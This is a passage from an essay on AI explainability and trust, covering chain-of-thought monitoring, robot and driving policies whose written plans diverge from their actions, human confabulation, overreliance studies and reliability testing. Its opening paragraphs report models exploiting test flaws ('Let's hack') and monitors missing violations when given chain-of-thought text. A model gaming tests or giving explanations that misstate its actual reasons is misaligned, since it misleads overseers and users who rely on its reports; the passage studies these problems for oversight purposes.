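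Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that they made chains of thought easier to monitor by rewarding text that carries information about the model's output. This should help a supervisor predict what a model will do, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation. The text "I will refuse" would predict a refusal perfectly without giving a reason for it.

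Reading a model's chain of thought can make supervision worse. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one model checked records of another model's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it also received the other model's full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Exame reports that OpenAI published these figures without giving the number of records or explaining the difference. In other research, reading the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

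An admission in a model's written reasoning is generally better evidence than the absence of one. Korbak and colleagues point out that models which exploit a flaw in a test often write things like "Let's hack", which an investigator should not ignore. But if the text contains nothing suspicious, and the model could have done the same thing without writing out its reasoning, the investigator has learned much less.

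### Robots that write a plan before they move

Some robot policies now write a chain of thought before they move, which researchers call embodied reasoning. Developers train these policies on demonstrations with written plans attached, as *Do What You Say* (2025) explains. For the instruction "turn on the stove", the policy might write that the stove is on the right and that it must turn the knob, then produce the movements. Developers hope people will be able to read and correct the plan. Trinh and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people's corrections to the text raised a robot's success rate on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

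Trinh and colleagues measured how much the text controls the movements of DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short plan before every ten movements. In a simulated kitchen scene with ten possible tasks, they replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the plan or both. They carried out 600 runs under each condition and counted a run as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

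| Instruction | Plan that the policy acted on | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with the wrong objects inserted | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Its own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | The plan it would have written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, and restoring the correct plan raised its success rate by almost 48 percentage points, so the plan does influence its movements. Trinh's team had expected a larger effect. They predicted that success would come within 15 points of the normal rate, but it was 38 points below that rate.

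The second row is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the plan as an explanation. In about three-quarters of those runs, the robot did the right thing although its plan named the wrong objects, so anyone reading the plan to find out what the robot was doing would have been misled. The researchers had altered these plans, so the results don't show how often the policy's own plans are wrong, but they do show that the robot can act without following its plan. The text also seemed to matter less in three other sets of tasks, where the camera image gave the policy more of the information it needed and inserting the wrong objects lowered performance by between 3 and 6 points.

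These results come from simulations of one policy, and other policies behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which a policy called GraspVLA received a plan for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the plan 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a policy act after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how far the movement differs from the one it makes after all of them. A large difference means that the later steps mattered. In a faster version of the system, where the robot may act on slightly outdated text, the later steps generally mattered less.

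A self-driving car's stated plan sometimes contradicts its movement. Foutter and colleagues inserted hazards into images of 66 road scenes. When the hazard was a cyclist, a driving model called Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. In an earlier comparison of 200 driving scenes, they found that training often improved a model's driving even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

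Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and movements consistent with one another. On recordings from German roads, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model trained only to drive accurately, but its planned path was about 4% less accurate. In the scenes with inserted hazards, it gave a correct reason and a matching movement 7.6% of the time, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, a difference that could easily be luck. They also acknowledge that a consistent text may still be a rationalisation, because the model might compute the movement without using the text.

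The argument that long reasoning must appear in the text may apply less to robots than to other systems. A robot that plans a week of meals may need to write its reasoning down, but a car can brake for a cyclist without a long series of steps. Written reasons are therefore probably least dependable for the quick reactions that most often matter after an accident.

### People are unreliable witnesses too

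People often explain their own behaviour wrongly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases infer the causes of their choices from common ideas about why people choose things, rather than observing those causes. Claude did much the same when it described carrying the 1.

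In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their supposed choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

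Both experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false. They involved choices that people had little reason to think hard about, so they don't prove that someone who has spent a month deciding whether to move house is equally mistaken about why. Still, we trust people with serious decisions even though their accounts of their reasons are imperfect, so it would be unfair to reject a machine merely because its self-reports are imperfect too.

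We trust people on grounds other than their self-reports, such as their training and their record. A doctor who gives a reason for one decision must also answer to colleagues if she ignores it in the next. When a lot is at stake, we look for other evidence, as the investigators in Tempe did when they used video to establish where the operator had been looking. Engineers can also rerun a network with one thing changed, which psychologists can't do with a shopper. The fallibility of people's own accounts is therefore a poor excuse for a company to sell a talking robot without testing its explanations.

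### What a design code should accept

Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers is easy to understand but wrong about the causes, so it doesn't count as transparency under IEEE 7001, even though nobody meant to deceive. The same applies to a robot that answers its user's "why" questions with clear but false explanations.

A chain of thought is more useful because the robot writes it before acting. A manufacturer can honestly supply it as the text the robot wrote, but not as a full list of the robot's reasons. To claim more, the manufacturer would have to test the stated reasons by rerunning the network on edited recordings, as crash investigators could. If a robot wrote that it stopped for a child but still stopped with the child removed from the images, the child was not the deciding reason. The robot might have had a second reason to stop that the text left out.

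The manufacturer could repeat this test on many recorded events and report in the manual how often the robot's stated reasons were correct. An owner who knew that they were right nine times out of ten would know both the likely cause of an action and how uncertain it was. After a serious accident, investigators would need to run the test on that particular event, and until then they should treat the robot's explanation as they would a witness's statement.

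## What explanations do to people's trust

Winfield and colleagues wrote that transparency matters to users because it "both builds and calibrates confidence" in a system. When a care robot explains why it won't hand over a bottle of pills, the explanation builds its owner's confidence if she trusts the robot more after hearing it. It calibrates her confidence if she comes to trust the robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Experiments have produced much more evidence that explanations build confidence than that they calibrate it.

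### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People rely on alarm clocks and bridges when they make plans that depend on them, but most philosophers think trust involves something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an influential proposal by Annette Baier, who argued that the people we trust can betray us, while those we merely rely on can only disappoint us. She thought this was because trusting people means counting on their goodwill. If she is right, nobody can properly trust a robot, because it has no goodwill, but people can trust its makers and feel betrayed if the makers hid a fault.

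Experiments on AI seldom measure trust in Baier's sense. Some ask people how much they trust a system, and others measure reliance by recording how often people follow its advice. Reported trust and reliance can differ. For example, a nurse may tell a researcher that she distrusts an alarm and still run whenever it sounds.

Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim". She wanted more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, and cited the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research and its influence, people need some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand to place trust well.

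In 2004 the engineers John Lee and Katrina See applied a similar idea to machines, in a review that researchers still use. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They also wanted people's trust to vary with the function and the moment. A driver who has the same moderate trust in her car's autopilot on a dry motorway and in snow may be right on average, but trust it too little on the motorway and too much in snow.

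In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they suggest measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. Someone who trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional will trust it just as much when its predictions get worse, so her trust was never warranted. A behavioural version is easier to apply in most experiments. It counts trust as warranted when a person's reliance on a system matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

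On this account, a good explanation of a bad system should make people trust it less. Jacovi and colleagues also point out that trust requires risk. An experiment doesn't measure trust if people have nothing to lose or already know the answer. This is a fair criticism of many studies that pay volunteers a few dollars to label short texts.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Suppose a system advises a doctor on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and the doctor makes the final decision. There are four possible outcomes.

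| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | Correct decision | Wrong decision (overreliance) |
| The doctor overrides it | Wrong decision (underreliance) | Correct decision |

Anything that makes the doctor follow the system more often moves cases from the bottom row to the top, which improves her decisions in the left-hand column and worsens them in the right-hand column.

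An invented example shows how explanations can raise agreement and lower accuracy. A diagnostic system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a doctor follows it in 72 of those 80 cases and in 6 of the 20 where it is wrong. The hospital then adds fluent explanations that make nearly every diagnosis sound reasonable.

| | Follows, system right (of 80) | Follows, system wrong (of 20) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
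|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 6 | 78% | 72 + 14 = 86% |
| With explanations | 76 | 16 | 92% | 76 + 4 = 80% |

A questionnaire would probably show that the doctor now trusts the system more. She agrees with it 14 points more often, but her accuracy has dropped 6 points, to exactly what the system would have achieved alone.

In general, if p is the proportion of cases in which the system is right, and a and b are the rates at which the doctor follows right and wrong advice, then

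accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

change in accuracy = p · Δa − (1 − p) · Δb

where Δ stands for the change that the explanations bring about. In the example this is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6 points.

By the same formula, if the explanations had made the doctor follow *all* advice 10 points more often, right or wrong, her accuracy would have gone up by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. She would still be no better at recognising bad advice. If a system is right more than half the time, persuading people to follow its advice more often is enough to improve their decisions. A study that reports only higher accuracy therefore hasn't shown that the explanations calibrated anyone's trust. To show that, researchers have to report separately what people did when the system was wrong.

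### Following a robot that has already failed

In the best-known experiment on too much trust in robots, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

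All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers in all, and some of the others saw the robot stop while an experimenter told them it had broken down. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

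This trust was unwarranted by Jacovi's test, because the researchers made the robot worse and people relied on it just as much. But following the robot was more reasonable than it sounds. The exit at the back was real, and the volunteers, mostly students, may have assumed that a university wouldn't lead them into danger. In earlier studies without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes, so time pressure probably mattered too.

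Robinette's robot offered no reasons. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested whether more transparency would help when a family's healthcare robot contradicts what a person remembers. Participants tended to follow the robot over human memory. Many did so even when they suspected that it was malfunctioning or that somebody had tampered with it, whether its communication was low or high in transparency.

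Other researchers study whether an explanation can restore trust after a robot fails. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), which had 19 people in each of two groups, trust dropped in both groups after the robot let them down. It later recovered to an average rating of 7.89 among people given an explanation and 6.21 among those who weren't. Apologies seem to restore less trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressive apology made people feel better about working with it, but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. After as few as two errors, they were less willing to give it more work.

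These studies can't show whether the recovered trust was warranted, because the researchers usually wrote the explanations themselves. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for instance, a robot that had gone to the wrong room could say that a smudge on its cameras had caused the error and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. If true, this is a good reason to expect better next time, but a person who hears it can't check and would presumably be just as reassured if the lens were still dirty.

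### Advice with reasons attached

Experiments on advice make it easier to separate the four outcomes, because researchers know which advice was wrong. In several experiments with 3,800 people in total, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, and others saw only its prediction.

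People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following it when that was useful. When the model's prediction for an unusual apartment was badly wrong, people who could see the formula corrected it less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from noticing how unusual the apartment was. The formula was a complete and faithful account of every prediction, so unfaithfulness can't be the reason.

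Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave about 1,600 people an AI adviser that was roughly as accurate as they were. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer questions from the American law-school admission test. Working with the AI improved people's results on some tasks, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

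Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used two popular tools, one that displays SHAP values and one that displays the curves of an additive model. The researchers had planted faults in the data that the displays could have exposed. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too readily, and few could describe accurately what the charts showed. Jacovi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some mathematical understanding of a model doesn't protect people from unwarranted trust.

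The most worrying result comes from medicine. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. They then received predictions from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one that, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in everybody aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also got a heat map.

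| What the clinicians received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the picture irrelevant to the disease, such as bone. An alert clinician could have taken this as a warning, as the researchers in the horse example did with the copyright tag. But the maps reduced the damage by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this way. These were cases in an online survey, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients, though they would also have less time.

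### Do the newer studies overturn these results?

Newer evidence fairly consistently links explanations to greater trust as an attitude. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people rated their trust at 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with few or none. Neither result shows whether the extra trust was warranted.

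The largest recent analysis of performance looks more favourable to explanations than the older experiments do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the smaller number of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). People's gain over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

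Taken at face value, that last result contradicts Bansal's. But people gain over working alone whenever they defer more to an AI that is better than they are, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gains were in fact largest where the AI was the stronger partner. Explanations that simply persuade people could therefore produce the whole effect, as the formula above predicts. The comparison was also exploratory. The researchers didn't correct for the number of factors they examined, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in further ways. (AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.)

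Reviews of medical studies have a similar weakness. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. In one of its examples, correct neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received both an AI's help and SmoothGrad maps, but the AI's answers alone might account for the improvement. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested predictions and explanations separately by having ten sonographers estimate the age of a foetus in three stages. The model's predictions improved their estimates considerably. Adding explanations made little further difference on average, and some sonographers did worse with them.

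Several recent experiments do distinguish right advice from wrong, and their results resemble the older ones:

| Experiment | What explanations changed | What happened when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) | Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice | No sign that explanations helped people tell wrong advice from right |
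| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) | Reliance rose, but accuracy hardly changed | Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) | Written explanations often persuaded people with no AI experience | They persuaded 73.3% of the time, against 76.7% when the AI was right |

The first of these is the most encouraging, since people relied on the AI more appropriately and the researchers measured no clear drop in justified overrides. But if the AI was usually right, the gain could have come from people agreeing with it more often in general. The analysis of wrong predictions in the second experiment was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

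Explanations don't reliably correct underreliance either. In a small experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also reading its explanation, they got 48.8% right, although they were more confident. They had learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they could probably have done much better by simply agreeing with it.

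The newer studies therefore don't overturn the older conclusion, but they suggest that explanations can raise average accuracy when the system is better than its users, which is increasingly common. How reassuring this is depends on the remaining errors. A hospital may accept a few more missed diagnoses in exchange for many more correct ones, provided that the missed ones don't all occur in the same kind of patient, as they would with Jabbour's biased model.

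### When checking is cheap

Explanations help some people recognise bad advice. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suspected that people accept wrong answers because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. In five experiments, they asked 731 people to find the way out of mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers in small mazes. In large ones, an explanation that drew the AI's route made people accept fewer wrong answers, because they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. Offering more money for correct answers made checking even more attractive.

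Suppose a person takes 60 seconds to solve a large maze alone and 5 seconds to check a route, and the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 mazes. Without routes, the person can check an answer only by solving the maze, so being sure of all 100 takes 100 minutes. With routes, checking takes about 8 minutes and solving the mazes the AI got wrong takes another 20, so the person gets every answer right in less than a third of the time.

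Most explanations in the other experiments don't make the answer easier to check. A heat map on a lung X-ray shows a radiologist where the model found its evidence, but she still has to read the X-ray to judge that evidence, as she would have without the model. The weights in a formula for pricing apartments don't show whether a particular apartment is unusual. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve the decisions people make with AI only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The evidence mostly supports a slightly more specific condition, that an explanation helps when it lets a person check an answer with less effort than working it out alone.

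Language models are a useful test because they can justify an answer with argument alone or cite sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers if the response included sources or if the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can look up a source, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. An explanation with no visible contradictions might therefore do more harm if the answer is wrong.

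People can also learn which advice to accept, as long as they find out afterwards whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's team, comparing people working with AI against the better of the two alone. The combination did worse when people received explanations but never learned the right answers (g = −0.31). It tended to do better when they received both (g = 0.30), though the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

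Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers, and none compared participants who got them with participants who didn't, so the contrast could reflect other differences between the studies. A 2024 experiment by Daehwan Ahn and colleagues varied both this feedback and explanations. Feedback affected trust more than explanations did, but neither improved people's performance very much. Feedback is also slow or absent in many jobs. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

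Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose replacements for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some had to decide first and could then revise their choice, others had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs all reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy mental effort. A company that chooses a design by asking customers which they prefer may well pick one that is less effective at reducing overreliance.

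A less tiresome approach is to adapt the explanation to how much the person already trusts the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests explanations that support the AI's answer when trust is low and explanations that argue against it when trust is high. It reports up to 38% less inappropriate reliance. But the approach requires a good estimate of the person's trust, and a dishonest company could use the same estimate to decide when a customer needs persuading.

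The explanations that work best in these experiments often don't reveal why the system reached its answer. A route through a maze is just as useful if separate software drew it after the network had picked an exit, and a source can support a claim even if the language model never used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants had the full cause of the model's decisions, as Premise 1 requires, and still missed its largest errors. Someone following a line through a maze can catch every error without knowing how the network works. Causes matter more to an engineer who has to repair the system.

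Checking also takes time, which a robot's user may not have. A nurse can compare a care robot's suggested dose with the patient's chart before the patient takes it. But any explanation of a self-driving car's swerve will reach the passenger after the car has moved, so she has to decide whether to rely on the car before she gets in.

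## Whether tested reliability can stand in for explanation

A passenger can find out how often driverless cars crash before she gets into one. If the record is good enough, it may be all she needs to trust the car. According to Premise 1, however, trusting a system's serious decisions requires finding out why it made them. Several philosophers think this premise is mistaken, and their preferred examples come from medicine.

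### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine doesn't meet the standard many people set for medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) spells out the parallel. If doctors may prescribe a drug without being able to explain how it works, or why it harms some patients and not others, it seems they may also rely on an AI that is generally reliable.

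London also pointed out that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed it would stop the cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed that it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He concluded that regulators should limit an AI system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He also wanted trials comparing a system with ordinary care before doctors use it, and further checks of its accuracy afterwards.

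This is a strong case against premise 1 as it stands, because we rightly trust lithium with serious matters. But a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a network may have learned to rely on a text marker that only one hospital's X-ray machines print. A successful trial at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that a network will work at another than it would be for a drug.

The pneumonia model that ranked asthmatics as low-risk is a harder case for London's argument. He argued that the model correctly predicted who dies under ordinary care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home without validating it for that purpose. But validating it on old records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have revealed it, but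 only by sending home asthmatics with pneumonia, whereas reading the model's rule revealed it without harming anyone.

### Computational reliabilism

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if they have no idea how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing its results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

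Put that way, the claim is hardly controversial, but it is difficult to establish that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations, none of which requires anyone to follow the calculation. The developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data. They vary the model to see whether a result reflects something real or only a flaw in how they built it. They also look at the history of similar systems, including the failures, and ask experts in the field to judge the results.

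They also argue against relying on transparency. Engineers usually make a black box transparent by adding a second program that produces a heat map or a decision tree. But the second program is opaque too, so we would still need a reason to believe that its output describes the black box. This is a fair objection to anyone who takes a heat map on trust, but a weaker one when an engineer uses the map only as a hint for an experiment. It doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, since there is no second program.

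Durán and Jongsma are less opposed to transparency than their title suggests. Towards the end they accept it as a further indicator of reliability, and even call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) is firmer, and makes justification depend on indicators outside the algorithm, such as test metrics, the skills of its developers and the research culture they work in. One example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. On Durán's account, someone who asks only for transparency could find the algorithm's verdict justified because its workings are visible, while someone who looks at the indicators would reject the algorithm as unreliable. That seems right, since seeing how a method works doesn't make it reliable.

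The most recent formulation, in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), is more cautious. It holds that a reliable process provides "defeasible reasons", which something else can override, to use its outputs in action and further deliberation. For example, a nurse has a good reason to accept a dose recommended by a reliable system, but loses that reason when she notices that the chart gives the patient's weight as 7 kilograms instead of 70.

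Even when an algorithm works properly, its reliability isn't enough to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of Durán and Jongsma's argument persuasive but still saw reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that many of their critics questioned both whether reliability can replace transparency and whether it is sufficient for trust.

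### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the case for reliability with a question on Twitter. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon that cured 90% of its patients but couldn't explain how it worked and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether the law should forbid the AI to operate.

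Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, replied that we should talk about the other 10%. If the AI's training data came mostly from white men, it might do consistently worse for black people and women. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops her point by asking how far the AI's failures overlap with the human's. If the AI fails only on the most severe cases, and the human fails on those and others besides, everyone should choose the AI. But perhaps the AI fails on unusual tumours, which don't bother the human surgeon much. Some invented figures show what follows:

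| Patients | AI surgeon cures | Human surgeon cures |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with typical tumours | 78 | 64 |
| 20 with unusual tumours | 12 | 16 |
| All 100 | 90 | 80 |

Hinton's percentages are correct in this example, but a patient with an unusual tumour should still choose the human surgeon. A hospital that sent each patient to the better surgeon for their type of tumour would cure 94 patients (78 + 16), more than either surgeon could alone.

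The table contains only outcomes, so this is not a point in favour of explanation. Answering Crawford's objection requires a more detailed record, which a hospital can compile without understanding the AI. Understanding helps earlier, when somebody has to think of dividing the patients by type of tumour. There are endless ways to divide a hundred patients, and after a few divisions each group is too small to be very informative.

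Baeza-Yates, in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), would prefer a third option, a human surgeon with AI support. He thinks AI surgeons should probably be legal, with strict rules about training data and tests for bias, and a duty to warn patients for whom the system is unsuitable, as medicine leaflets do. He also points out that AI surgeons learn from the work of excellent human surgeons, who become excellent by practising on routine cases. If the AI takes all the routine cases because it is better at them, nobody will be good enough to teach the next version, so some patients would have to accept the worse surgeon for everybody's long-term benefit.

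### Do we hold machines to a standard that people fail?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that worries about opaque algorithms depend on too high an opinion of people. They review evidence that human decisions also have serious transparency problems, and argue that AI does little worse in some respects and better in others. The example of the shoppers who invented reasons for choosing a pair of stockings supports this argument.

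Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in steps:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So that concern is mistaken.

Hill attacks the second step, which does look like the weak one. An inspector who wants one restaurant's kitchen cleaner isn't mistaken just because another restaurant's kitchen is equally dirty. He may want both cleaner, or he may start with the one that is easier to clean. The argument better supports a narrower claim. If a hospital has to choose between a doctor and a more accurate machine, and neither can give a trustworthy account of its reasons, opacity is no reason to choose the doctor.

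There may also be good reasons for a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some kinds of situation. One plausible reason is scale. A loan officer who is prejudiced against a neighbourhood affects the few hundred people who come to her desk, and some of them can try a colleague, but a bank's model with the same bias affects every applicant from that neighbourhood.

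We also know a lot about people before we test them. A driving test takes less than an hour, which would be far too small a sample if the examiner had nothing else to go on. It works because anyone who can park, read signs and hold a conversation can presumably also recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber's software drove competently enough in ordinary traffic but couldn't do that. With a machine, testing has to replace all this background knowledge, which takes a great deal of testing.

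### Two hundred and seventy-five million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars kills people at a rate of F per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

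To be 95% confident that the fleet is no more dangerous than people, set F to the human rate and find the distance at which a fleet that dangerous would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years to show that they are as safe as human drivers, even if nobody died. One death would raise the distance required from about 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Showing that the cars are somewhat *safer* than people would take billions of miles.

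Since 2.996 is almost 3, you need about 3N attempts without an event to be reasonably sure that it happens less than once in N attempts. The more frequent the event, the fewer attempts this takes. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, for which fewer than 4 million miles without an injury are enough.

When a company updates its software every few weeks, each version may count as a new system. If so, the count of test miles restarts with every update and no fleet will ever finish testing. Otherwise, somebody needs a reason to believe that the old miles still apply. Engineers who change one hand-written rule, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash, have a reason if they can trace what the rule affects, but engineers who retrain an end-to-end network usually don't. Some understanding of the system is therefore useful even to people who care only about its record, because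 it lets them judge how much of the record still applies after an update.

### What Waymo's record shows so far

The best test of this approach is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared crashes over the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, though the plausible range is from 39% to 99%. At junctions, they had 96% fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

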